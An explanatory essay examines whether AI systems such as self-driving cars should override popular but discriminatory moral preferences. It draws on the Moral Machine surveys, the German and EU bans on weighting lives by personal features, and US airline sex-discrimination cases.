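# Overriding popular but discriminatory moral preferences in AI systems

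## What it means to correct a popular moral preference

When researchers ask people whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash, most choose a child over an elderly person. Germany's transport minister appointed a panel of experts to write guidelines for such cars. Their guidelines rule out this preference by banning "any distinction based on personal features" in unavoidable accidents, and they list age first among those features (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017).

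A popular preference here is a moral preference that most of the people asked, or most of a system's users, express. To correct one is to make a system depart from it deliberately, on the grounds that it is discriminatory. The issue arises in cars, but also in software that helps to allocate donated kidneys, screen job applicants, set insurance prices, moderate social media or hold conversations. The disputed preferences usually depend on a personal feature, such as age, sex, disability or status, rather than a feature of the situation, such as the number of people at risk. Correction requires someone to have considered the preference and decided against it, so a car that treats a doctor and a homeless person alike because its cameras cannot tell them apart does not count.

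### How popular preferences reach a machine

Surveys are the most visible way for popular moral preferences to get into AI systems. The Moral Machine, a website about self-driving-car crashes, has collected forty million decisions from visitors around the world, according to its creators' Behavioral Scientist article, *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*. Researchers can use such choices to estimate how much weight people give to each characteristic of the victims, then build those weights into software. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes work that used the Moral Machine data to train models that predict the moral judgments of individuals and groups.

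Ratings are a second route, and the usual one for language models. Developers show human raters two answers to the same request and record which one they prefer. From many such comparisons they fit a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the assumption that most often connects choices with scores: the probability that a person picks an option is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility. For two options A and B this gives

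P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[U(A) − U(B)]))

where U is the utility of an option and β measures how reliably people choose what they value more. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the better option. Suppose that 88 per cent of raters prefer A. With β set to 1, the formula places A about 2 units above B. A system that simply maximises utility will then pick A every time, so a preference that 88 people in 100 hold governs all 100 cases. Nothing in the calculation separates a preference for the clearer of two answers from a preference for the job candidate with a man's name.

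People's everyday choices can also shape a system without anyone asking them a moral question. Recommender systems infer what users like from clicks and other behaviour, and show them more of it. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, studied two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks posts from a user's friends, which people tend to react to automatically, while People You May Know suggests new friends, whom people choose more deliberately. News Feed was less likely to show white users posts from their Black friends, and Muslim users posts from their Hindu friends. Agan and colleagues found no detectable bias in the friend suggestions.

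The two algorithms differ in more than how hurried their users are, so the Facebook comparison alone cannot show that haste caused the difference in bias. A laboratory experiment in the same study partly addresses this by randomly assigning people to choose in a hurry or at leisure. According to a summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, a recommender trained on the rushed choices was more biased against other groups than one trained on the unrushed choices. It was also more biased than the people whose choices it was trained on.

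### Direct and indirect discrimination

The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which covers only race and ethnic origin, defines two kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of race or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule would put people of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The same two concepts also apply to sex, age, disability and other protected characteristics.

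The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Discrimination* illustrates indirect discrimination with an employer who fires everyone shorter than 5 feet 10 inches. The policy doesn't mention sex, but far more women than men lose their jobs. Height is a proxy here, a permitted variable that carries information about a forbidden one. Proxies are a persistent problem in statistical modeling because, even after the column for sex is deleted, a model can partly reconstruct it from height, occupation and many other variables.

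In another of the encyclopedia's examples, which closely resembles the problem of popular preferences, a restaurant owner knows that racist customers will stay away if he hires staff of a certain race. Race is then relevant to his profits, and he may bear no ill will towards anyone. Refusing to hire on that basis still seems discriminatory, because the customers' preference explains his decision but doesn't change its effect on the applicant.

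Whether a preference is discriminatory can be a legal question, and the answer varies with place and date. The US federal government, for example, has been abandoning the idea of "disparate impact", which is roughly what Europeans call indirect discrimination. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to stop relying on it. In July 2026 the Education Department announced that it would no longer treat school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory unless the harm was intentional, as ABC News reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission followed in August, arguing that the doctrine effectively makes companies decide by race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

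Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, still defends the disparate-impact doctrine in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a résumé-scoring program must pass the same test as any older screening device, which is whether it measures what the job requires. Law360's *Employment Authority* noted in October 2026 that a disparate-impact case was on its way to the Supreme Court. For now, if a hiring model shuts out one group without anyone intending it, a European court may find it discriminatory even though several American regulators may take no interest in it.

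The word can also express a moral judgment, and people disagree more deeply about this use. Under the generic definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discriminating against people means disadvantaging them because of some trait they have, which may or may not be wrong. In ordinary speech, calling something discriminatory implies that it is wrong. Philosophers who agree that discrimination is usually wrong disagree about why. Some point to the harm it does, others to the disrespect it shows, and others to the demeaning message it sends. Someone who would save the child can therefore admit that the rule treats old people worse because of their age, but deny that it wrongs them, perhaps because the child has more years to lose. A designer has to win that argument if they rely on a moral judgment, but not if they rely on a legal ban.

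### Four senses of "what people want"

Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend or value, have long warned that "what people want" is ambiguous. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguished a person's instructions from the intentions behind them, and from the person's preferences and values. "Popular moral preference" has four senses that also need to be distinguished: a single choice, a stated policy preference, a preference held after reflection, and buying behaviour.

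A person's choice in a single case can conflict with their stated policy preference, which is their answer to a general question about how the system should treat all such cases. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the Moral Machine gave its users no way to ask for equal treatment, and the team behind it replied with unpublished data. After judging 13 crashes, users could open a page with a slider for each characteristic, where the midpoint meant giving it no weight. More than 585,000 people moved at least one slider. Their crash choices had favoured people of high social status, but on the slider for status they asked for equal treatment. The team concluded that these users would probably be unhappy with a car that acted on their crash choices. Status was the only characteristic with so clear a gap. On the slider for age, users still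 favoured the young.

Stated policies also have a weakness, since they shift with the wording. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) gives the figures for age. When Bigman and Gray offered the option of treating young and old "equally", 77.3 per cent took it. In a second study, where the option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features, 61.1 per cent did. Paulo and colleagues instead specified what the car would do, such as staying on course or choosing at random, and only 41.2 per cent preferred that to a rule based on age. They had only 102 participants and caution against direct comparison. Still, the same public can appear to reject age as a criterion or to favour it, depending on how concretely a researcher describes the alternative.

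A preference held after reflection is what a person would want once informed and given time to think. *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) lists this as a separate goal for AI systems and says the practical obstacle is that researchers would have to filter the preferences they observe. Reflection is closely related to endorsement, which means standing by a preference as a rule for how a system should act. People do not endorse every preference they reveal. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) observes that people often show racial and gender biases that they themselves reject and would want a machine to avoid. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly notes that clicks may not benefit the person who clicks or reflect that person's values.

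Preference in the sense of buying behaviour is what people pay for, keep using or reject. The restaurant's customers express their preference in this sense whether or not they would defend it aloud. In 2020 the Moral Machine team had no such evidence for self-driving cars, and pointed out that anyone who wants to settle the cars' ethics before they reach the market has only hypothetical choices to use as evidence. What people buy can differ from their preferences in all the other senses, since a person may sincerely endorse a rule for every car on the road and still prefer to own one that breaks it.

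These differences affect whether a correction overrides anyone. A designer who keeps social status out of a car's decisions goes against the crash choices of Moral Machine users but follows what the same users asked for on the sliders. It is harder to say the same about keeping age out, because the preference for the young also appeared on the sliders and in one of the later surveys.

### Users, citizens and the people affected

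"Most people" is also ambiguous. It can mean most users, most citizens, or most of the people affected by the system's decisions. For a hiring tool, the users are employers, the citizens are the voters whose laws govern hiring, and the people affected are the applicants. A preference can have majority support in one of these groups but not in another.

Visitors to the Moral Machine chose to take part. Its creators, writing in Behavioral Scientist, describe them as internet-connected, tech-savvy people who were curious about driverless cars, and warn policymakers against treating such data as the final word on public preference. Bigman and Gray recruited more representative samples, which roughly matched the American and British populations in age, gender and ethnicity. Neither study specifically sampled the people with the most at stake. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) argues that designers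 have a strong moral duty to find out what "affected parties really want and value", and *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* quotes the researchers Capel and Brereton making a similar point.

Consulting the people affected does not remove the problem, because the majority of them can outvote the group that a discriminatory rule would harm. Disabled people are a minority of patients, for example, and older people are a minority of pedestrians.

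### Where a designer can correct

Between the first survey question and the finished product there are five points at which a designer can intervene.

1. The question asked: Bigman and Gray added the option of equal treatment, and 97.9 per cent of the people who had it wanted men and women treated equally, whereas 87.7 per cent of those without it chose to save women.
2. The features admitted: the researchers behind the kidney exchange study left race out of their patient descriptions, so their algorithm could not learn to use it.
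3. The aggregation, or the way in which many people's preferences become one rule: a developer could give each affected group equal weight, so that a large group cannot simply outvote a small one.
4. A fixed rule over the output: the German commission's ban on distinctions by age or gender applies whatever the public prefers.
5. What users are told: a carmaker could inform buyers that the car ignores age and explain why.

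The points differ in how openly they set a preference aside. Changing the question may show that the preference was partly a product of the survey, in which case there is less to override. *Indecision Modeling*, which also studied choices between kidney patients, let participants flip a coin, and they may have done so because they thought an arbitrary choice between two patients was unfair. But a designer can also choose a wording because it produces the answer they want, as the different figures for age suggest.

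Leaving out a feature is simple and can be done without anyone downstream noticing. However, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* acknowledges that subtler forms of bias may remain, and proxies for the omitted feature are one way this can happen.

Every method of combining preferences, however technical it looks, depends on a decision about whose preferences count and how much. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that summed preferences are the right target at all, because the sum may not match what is morally acceptable. They propose that the relevant stakeholders negotiate standards for each kind of system.

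A fixed rule is the most open form of correction, since anyone can read it and object. The German commission also asked for guidance on programming to be as transparent as possible, made public and open to review by an independent body. Telling users that a preference is discriminatory may change what they endorse, but it leaves the machine's behaviour as it is.

### What the case for correction must answer

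One worry is paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices, or substituting one's own judgment for theirs, for their own good. A designer who claims to know what users would want on reflection can be accused of this. Legitimacy is a separate worry, because even a designer who is right about discrimination may lack the standing to settle the question for people who disagree. Another is adoption risk, the chance that people refuse, abandon or work around a system that departs from what they prefer. The Moral Machine team raised this risk when it warned that deaths which offend the public's ethics could derail the self-driving industry, and in Behavioral Scientist its members advised experts who dismiss a popular preference to prepare for the reaction.

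## Self-driving cars: public choices and the German ban on personal features

The Moral Machine is the largest survey of how people think self-driving cars should behave in a crash. German law now forbids cars from acting on several of the preferences the survey found. But the law may not have overridden what the public wanted, because many people answered differently when researchers asked the question another way.

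### The Moral Machine experiment

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed the choices that about 2.3 million people made on the Moral Machine website between June 2016 and December 2017. Each scenario showed a car that could not save everyone. Visitors saw one picture of what would happen if the car stayed on course and another of what would happen if it swerved, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. In one example, the brakes fail as two elderly men and an elderly woman cross the road against the signal. The car can run them over, or swerve and kill its passengers, who are a man, a woman and a boy.

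Visitors judged 13 scenarios per session. One was completely random. The other 12 compared groups of victims that differed in sex, age, physical fitness, social status, number, or species (human or pet), with two scenarios for each characteristic. In those 12, the software also randomly varied which group would survive if the car stayed on course, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. These nine dimensions and 20 characters produced about 26 million possible scenarios.

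A single click says little about a visitor's reasons. Someone who saves the passengers in the example might want to protect the boy, penalise the jaywalkers or keep the car from swerving. To separate such motives, Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, a method for estimating how much each attribute matters when people choose between whole packages of attributes. It relies on the randomisation. Over millions of scenarios, young characters are about as likely as old ones to be passengers or to be crossing illegally, so those differences cancel out. The researchers can then compare how often each age group survived:

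effect of age = P(spared if young) − P(spared if old)

The gap was 0.49. In a choice between the young and the old, visitors save exactly one group, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Visitors therefore saved the young about 75 times in 100 and the old about 25 times.

This figure is an average over choices, not the share of people who hold a preference, so it cannot establish on its own that most people want cars to favour the young. If half the visitors always saved the young and the other half ignored age, the effect would be 0.5, almost exactly what the experiment found. It would also be 0.5 if every visitor saved the young three times out of four.

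Saving the young was one of the three strongest preferences, along with saving humans rather than pets and saving more lives rather than fewer. The other personal features had smaller effects, with status mattering more than fitness and fitness more than sex. In most countries the effect was roughly between 0.2 and 0.5 for high status, and between 0 and 0.3 for women. Even at 0.3, visitors would save the woman only 65 times in 100. When Awad and colleagues ranked the individual characters, babies, girls, boys and pregnant women ranked highest, while criminals ranked below dogs.

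About 586,000 of the visitors gave demographic details. Only 27 per cent of these were women, most were in their twenties or thirties, and most had been to college, so they were not representative of any country's population. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match census data on sex, age, income and education, and the direction and order of almost all the effects stayed the same. But reweighting cannot correct for whatever made these people want to play a game about car crashes. The team also found that no demographic group they checked reversed a preference. Both men and women favoured women, and both older and younger respondents favoured the young. The preference for the young therefore did not come only from young people favouring their own age group, although the sample included few old people.

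The preferences also varied by region. Awad and colleagues found that the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three clusters: a Western one (North America and much of Europe), an Eastern one (countries such as Japan, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia), and a Southern one (Latin America, France and some territories with French ties). The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had the strongest preferences for sparing women and the fit. The preference for high status was stronger in countries with greater economic inequality, so a carmaker that programmed local preferences into its cars would give homeless pedestrians the worst odds in the most unequal countries.

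### Forced choice and apparent majorities

Bigman and Gray suspected that the survey format had produced much of this apparent preference for inequality. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to two versions of a survey. Both versions asked about one dimension at a time, for example whether a car should kill elderly people to save children or the reverse. One group had to choose whom to save, and its answers closely matched the Moral Machine results. The other group could also choose to treat both sets of people equally.

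As reported earlier, 87.7 per cent of the first group favoured saving women, while 97.9 per cent of the second favoured treating the sexes equally. Because participants were randomly assigned to the two versions, the groups should have held similar views. Only 2.1 per cent of the second group favoured either sex, so at least 85 people in 100 would apparently save women if forced to choose, but would prefer the car to ignore sex. A forced choice counts weak and strong preferences alike, so it can show a large majority for a preference that almost nobody endorses.

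Bigman and Gray imagined a version of the Moral Machine that made people choose between black and white victims. The totals might well have revealed a racial bias, but that would not mean that people wanted to share the road with cars that acted on it.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), answered that visitors to the Moral Machine could disregard age because every scenario varied several things at once. A person who thought age irrelevant could follow some other rule, such as never swerving, and if millions of people had done this, the effect of age would have vanished. This is a reasonable defence of the Moral Machine, but it doesn't apply to Bigman and Gray's two-option survey, where people had only age on which to base their choice. Awad and colleagues conceded that their visitors had no way to say outright that age should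 not count.

They also objected to the wording of the third option. The first two options used the word "kill" and the third did not, which made equal treatment sound harmless. An equally accurate wording would be that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this. Their second study, with 843 Americans, used the harsher wording described earlier, in which the third option also mentioned killing. As Awad and colleagues pointed out, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions than with the original wording. Different participants may explain part of the drop, since the harsher wording went to an online convenience sample and the original to more representative ones. Most people still wanted the car to ignore age, sex, fitness and status, but 53.1 per cent wanted it to spare law-abiding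 people over lawbreakers.

In a further study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One made its decisions using only features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk. The other also considered personal features, such as the victims' age, sex and status. The first car won 89.9 per cent of the votes. This is good evidence that people reject the personal features as a package, but weaker evidence about any one of them. Someone who wanted cars to favour children but was appalled by favouring the rich could vote against the second preference only by voting against the first too.

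The Moral Machine's sliders avoid this problem. The 585,531 people who adjusted them could favour the young and still ask for equal treatment on status, and they typically did. Equal treatment was also the most common position on sex and fitness. Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's crash choices, so anyone who left it alone appeared to confirm those choices. Awad and colleagues therefore looked separately at the people who had moved each slider and found the same pattern.

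A more serious uncertainty is what the users thought they were doing. In their 2020 reply, Awad and colleagues treat the sliders as a way to express how much each characteristic should matter, but in 2018 they had described the same page as a place where users reported how important they believed each characteristic had been in their decisions. A user who dragged the age slider towards the baby may have been describing their answers rather than endorsing a rule for cars. If so, the gap on social status would show that users had not noticed their own bias, not that they rejected it. The sliders are useful evidence of what users endorse, but weaker evidence than the number of users suggests.

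### What equal treatment tells a car to do

A car that is about to hit one of two people cannot follow an instruction to treat them equally. Paulo and colleagues argue that most people want impartiality, in the philosopher Bernard Gert's sense. A choice is impartial with respect to sex, for example, if sex has no influence on it. Impartiality excludes certain reasons but doesn't determine what the car should do, so the car needs a second rule. That rule could be to stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim from one crash to the next.

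Always staying on course and choosing at random have different results. Suppose a car is heading for a woman and could swerve into a man. If it always stays on course, the woman dies because she is in the way. Her sex plays no part, so the decision is impartial, but she does not have the same chance of survival as the man. A random choice would give her that chance. The drawback of random choice is that it would put three people on one path at the same risk as a single person on the other.

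Paulo and colleagues also describe a car that will kill both a mother and her child if it stays on course, but can swerve to hit only one of them. Staying on course is impartial, but it kills both when one could be saved. A more sensible policy would be to save as many people as possible, and to choose at random when several options save the same number.

Paulo and colleagues gave 102 participants three dilemmas to find out which impartial rules people prefer: a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, and a man or a woman. Each dilemma appeared three times, with a different impartial rule as the third option. Every option stated who would die, which answers the complaint that equal treatment had sounded harmless. Participants chose the impartial option 76.1 per cent of the time when it meant staying on course, 67.0 per cent when it meant a random choice, and 61.1 per cent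 when it meant alternating. They suggest that staying on course appeals to people because it doesn't involve a deliberate decision to kill someone.

The choice of dilemma mattered much more than the choice of rule. The table below compares these results with those from the sliders and from Bigman and Gray's reworded study. The last two columns give the share of participants who wanted the car to ignore the characteristic.

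| Characteristic | Most common slider answer | Ignore it: reworded study | Ignore it: concrete rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Equal treatment | 92.6% | 89.5% |
| Fitness | Equal treatment | 88.8% | Not asked |
| Social status | Equal treatment | 84.7% | 73.5% |
| Age | Save the young | 61.1% | 41.2% |
| Obeying traffic law | Save the law-abiding | Under 47% | Not asked |

The sample is small, so the 41.2 per cent for age has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and the true figure could be around half. The 41.2 per cent is also an average over three rules, and some of the people who rejected alternation may have disliked that rule rather than impartiality. Even so, far fewer people supported ignoring age than ignoring sex, and the same is true in the reworded study.

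### What German law forbids

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving began work in September 2016 under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Its members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Rule 9 of its guidelines strictly prohibits distinctions based on "age, gender, physical or mental constitution" in unavoidable accidents. These cover three of the four personal features in the Moral Machine. The rule does not name the fourth, social status, but the listed features appear to be examples under a general ban on using personal features.

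The commission justified the rule by relying on a 2006 judgment about hijacked aircraft, in which the Constitutional Court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because doing so would reduce them to mere instruments. The commission did not appeal to any survey. It reported in June 2017, more than a year before the Moral Machine results appeared, so it cannot have been responding to them. The members of parliament who later wrote the ban into law could have read the results.

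Most of the commission's explanation concerns whether a car may kill a few people to save many. It says little about why a car that can save only one of two people must not choose by age, but its discussion of numbers suggests an argument. The commission thought that programming a car to minimise casualties could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user equally. It compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. A rule that favours the young fails this test because it shifts risk from one identifiable group, the young, to another, the old. Its defenders could reply that everyone is young at some point, so the rule makes each person safer early in life and less safe later. This reply would not work for a rule that favours women. Even for age, it does not cover people who are already old when the cars arrive, since they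 would face the added risk without ever having had the benefit.

Rule 9 is unclear about whether a car may take the number of victims into account. It forbids anyone to "offset victims against one another", then adds that general programming to reduce injuries "may be justifiable". The commission explains that a car may not save several people by steering into a bystander who was safe. If several people are already in danger, however, choosing the course that kills the fewest seemed reasonable to the commission. The members could not fully agree on this and asked for further study.

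Germany's parliament made the ban on personal features binding in July 2021, when it added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. The wording comes from the government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021). A driverless vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system that is designed to prevent and reduce damage and gives human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it must provide for "keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale" (no further weighting based on personal characteristics).

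The German rule applies when a car cannot avoid *Gefährdung*, or endangerment, which is broader than death or injury. A car that shifted a risk of death from a child to a pensioner would seem to break the rule even if both survived. This makes the rule more relevant to real driving than the Moral Machine's scenarios, which assumed certainty about who was in front of the car and who would die. The ban can also be enforced through vehicle approval, because the Federal Motor Transport Authority does not issue an operating permit unless the manufacturer formally declares that the vehicle meets the requirements of section 1e.

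The Act covers only vehicles that drive themselves within approved areas. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, expect these to be mainly public and corporate transport, and regard the law as a cautious trial that parliament will later amend. They also note that it never defines "personal characteristics". Age and sex clearly qualify, but it is uncertain whether jaywalking does, since it is an action rather than a trait. Bigman and Gray nevertheless grouped it with the personal features.

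Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, argues instead that the law leaves manufacturers a decision they should not be making. Parliament adopted the commission's ban on personal features but not its ban on offsetting victims, and it did not require cars to protect the larger group either. A manufacturer could therefore comply with a car that swerves to save five people and kills one, or with a car that never swerves. A Mercedes representative had already said that the firm's cars would put their occupants first. The government responded with a 2022 decree that forbids manufacturers to rank the protection of people outside the car below that of the people inside it. Neither the decree nor the Act covers the choice between a larger group and a smaller one.

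Kirchmair argues that the state's duty to protect life under the European Convention on Human Rights may favour saving the larger group. He considers the hijacked aircraft a poor comparison because shooting it down would certainly kill the passengers, whereas a car chooses between different probabilities of harm. He adds that road users share the same dangers and cannot know in advance whether they will be in the larger or smaller group in a crash, so all of them have reason to accept a rule that lowers the overall risk. Most German legal scholars reject this reasoning because they read the constitution's guarantee of human dignity as a strict prohibition on weighing lives against each other.

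This gap concerns the number of people at risk, which is a feature of the situation. The public preference for saving more people is not discriminatory in the sense used here. It was among the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine, and the question about it was the only one of Bigman and Gray's original questions on which equal treatment was not the most common answer. German law thus gives manufacturers no instruction on the popular preference that would have been easiest to defend.

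The European Union has since adopted the ban on personal features. Its *Implementing Regulation 2022/1426*, which Kirchmair quotes, sets the technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles. When a risk to human life is unavoidable, the driving system may not use "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". Like the German Act, the regulation does not specify whether a car should protect the larger group. It also applies in France, which belongs to the cluster of countries where Moral Machine visitors most strongly favoured the young, women and the fit. Kirchmair found no federal or state rule on such dilemmas in the United States. Arizona, for instance, requires a driverless car to reduce the risk of a crash if its system fails, but does not address whom the car should endanger when someone must be at risk.

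### Which preferences the rule overrode

The ban on distinguishing by sex went against few people's stated wishes. Visitors to the Moral Machine saved women somewhat more often than men, but when researchers gave people the option of having cars ignore sex, around 90% or more chose it. The same seems to be true of fitness, although fewer studies have tested it. Social status affected people's crash choices more than sex or fitness did, but most people still rejected it as a basis for programming cars. On all three, German law matches what people say they want and differs only from the choices they make when they have to pick a victim.

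Jaywalking could turn out differently. If German courts decide that breaking a traffic rule is a personal characteristic, the law will have overridden a preference that a narrow majority of Bigman and Gray's American participants endorsed even when they could choose otherwise. That preference would be harder to call discriminatory, since it is based on what a person has done.

Age is the clearest case of a preference that the law overrode. Depending on how the question was worded, between 22.7 and 58.8 per cent of the people surveyed declined to treat young and old alike. None of these surveys was designed to represent the German public. If German opinion is in that range, the ban overrides the preference of at least a substantial minority and possibly a majority.

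## Airline passengers and the rule against customer preference in employment law

In the 1960s, pollsters asked American airline passengers whether they preferred stewards or stewardesses. A large majority preferred women, even though they could answer that they had no preference. These passengers were judging a real service, whereas most of the evidence about self-driving cars comes from people imagining crashes. Pan American World Airways cited the passengers' preference in court to defend its refusal to hire men, and eventually lost. American judges have since spent more than fifty years working out when an employer may discriminate because its customers want it to.

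### What a "bona fide occupational qualification" is

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to reject applicants because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer may still hire by religion, sex or national origin if it can prove that this is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning a genuine job requirement that is "reasonably necessary to the normal operation of that particular business or enterprise". Congress made no such exception for race or colour.

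Congress added sex to the bill at the last minute and left little guidance on how wide the exception was. According to the historical essay *Male Stewardesses*, Representative Charles Goodell, who drafted the exception for sex, gave the example of "an elderly woman who wants a female nurse". The bill's Senate managers mentioned a French restaurant that wants a French cook. Customers' wishes seem to matter in both examples, so Pan Am had some reason to think they would matter on an aeroplane.

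### The passenger survey and the 1970 trial

Celio Diaz applied to be a flight attendant at Pan Am in 1967. The airline rejected him because he was a man, and he sued on behalf of all the men it had turned away. Judge Fulton of the Southern District of Florida ruled for the airline in *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways, Inc.* (1970).

Until 1944 Pan Am hired only men as flight attendants, who also moored seaplanes and carried baggage. For the next 15 years it hired both sexes. When jets arrived, it decided that an attendant's main job was to reassure passengers and make them comfortable, and that the women it had employed did this better on average than the men. From 1959 it hired only women for most of its network, and from 1965 for all of it.

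The Air Transport Association, which represented the airlines, commissioned a survey of passengers after Congress passed the Act. The judge did not accept every detail of the survey as exact, but thought it strongly confirmed what Pan Am and Eastern Air Lines had observed. The first three rows below show whom passengers preferred overall, and the last two show what all passengers preferred at particular moments in a flight.

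| | Prefer a stewardess | No preference | Prefer a steward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All passengers | 79% | 18% | 3% |
| Women | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Men | 85% | 14% | 2% |
| If the flight is rough | 61% | 24% | 15% |
| In an emergency | 25% | 24% | 54% |

Passengers could say that they had no preference, so these figures did not come from a forced choice. Most women gave the same answer, so men's tastes cannot explain the figures either. But the survey asked passengers whom they would rather have serve them, and someone can prefer a stewardess without thinking that an airline should turn away every male applicant. The survey therefore does not show that passengers endorsed Pan Am's rule. The answers about emergencies also suggest a stereotype that women soothe people and men take charge when there is real danger.

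As well as the survey, Judge Fulton relied on testimony from Eric Berne, a psychiatrist who appeared for Pan Am. Berne described the cabin as a "sealed enclave" that makes people anxious, bored and excited. He thought that many male passengers would resent a steward who seemed more masculine than they were and react badly to one who seemed less so, while women might find a steward's attention intrusive. Diaz's lawyers offered little evidence against this testimony, and the judge found much of it persuasive.

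The judge accepted that an average difference between the sexes would not justify excluding all men if Pan Am could pick out the men who were good at the work, but Pan Am convinced him that it could not. It interviewed 25,000 to 30,000 people a year for about 1,000 jobs, could not watch them at work before hiring them, and had tried and abandoned psychological tests. Raymond Katzell, an industrial psychologist, testified that an applicant's sex was the best initial test available for the personality the airline wanted. Proxy discrimination usually involves a permitted trait standing in for a protected one, but Pan Am was using sex as a stand-in for qualities it was allowed to look for, such as a genuine interest in other people's comfort.

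Diaz's supporters objected that the same reasoning would let customers' racial prejudice justify racial discrimination. The judge replied that the Act contained no exception allowing racial discrimination. This answers the legal objection, but it doesn't explain why customers' preferences should justify excluding men from an occupation but not discriminating by race.

### Why the appeals court reversed the judgment

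In *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways, Inc.* (1971), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Pan Am. It did not dispute the survey or the finding that women were better at comforting passengers. The court based its decision on the word "necessary" in the Act, which it read as requiring "a business necessity test, not a business convenience test". Under this test, an employer may insist on one sex only if hiring both would undermine "the essence of the business operation".

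The court reasoned that an airline's primary function is to carry passengers safely. A pleasant cabin may be important, but it is tangential to that function, and nobody had suggested that stewards, 283 of whom Pan Am still employed, made flying less safe. The court rejected the argument about hiring for the same reason. Even if Pan Am could not tell which men would be good at soothing passengers, soothing them was not necessary to its business. The airline could still judge each applicant's ability to look after people.

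The court also thought it would be "totally anomalous" to let customers' preferences decide whether sex discrimination was lawful, since it was largely "these very prejudices the Act was meant to overcome". Customer preference could count only if it was based on the company's inability to perform its primary function.

These two reasons for disregarding the passengers' preference can conflict. If the preference doesn't count because it concerns something inessential, then one strong enough to keep the planes empty might count, however prejudiced it was. But if Congress meant to overcome such prejudices, their strength is no reason to give in to them.

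The airlines had also helped to create the preference that Pan Am cited. *Male Stewardesses* recounts that most refused to hire married women and made stewardesses resign if they married, and that many forced them to retire at 32 or 35, so passengers grew used to being looked after by young, single women. Stewardesses who wanted to end these rules had a reason to support the men's claims, because the same argument could be used to defend the rules. In 1965 the chief lawyer of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, had suggested that if an airline could insist on hiring women, it could also insist that they be young and unmarried. After the ruling in 1971, every American airline had to start hiring men, although Pan Am never hired Diaz.

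### Southwest's "love" campaign

Southwest Airlines later argued in *Wilson v. Southwest Airlines Co.* (Northern District of Texas, 1981) that femininity was essential to its particular business. According to the court's opinion, Southwest had $143 in the bank at the end of 1970 and had not yet flown any aircraft. It turned to an advertising agency, which proposed an image of feminine youth and vitality to attract businessmen. Attendants in hot pants served "love bites" (toasted almonds), and the company's shares traded under the symbol LUV. Southwest hired only women as flight attendants and ticket agents. Gregory Wilson sued on behalf of more than 100 men who had applied for these jobs.

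Southwest had weaker evidence than Pan Am that its passengers preferred women. In a 1979 survey, they ranked "courteous and attentive hostesses" fifth among the things that mattered to them, behind on-time and frequent departures. The survey had no question about how they would feel about stewards. Another survey, which Southwest's lawyers requested for the trial, included one, but the question opened with the statement that the airline's "Love Image" was one of the reasons people chose it. Judge Patrick Higginbotham gave that survey no weight.

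By then, courts had combined *Diaz* with an earlier case into a two-step test. The employer must first show that the job requires one sex because all or substantially all members of the other sex could not do it. It must then show that this requirement is reasonably necessary to the essence of the business. Southwest conceded that men could perform the basic duties, and on its short flights attendants had time for little else. Judge Higginbotham concluded that "love" was the way attendants did the job rather than the job itself.

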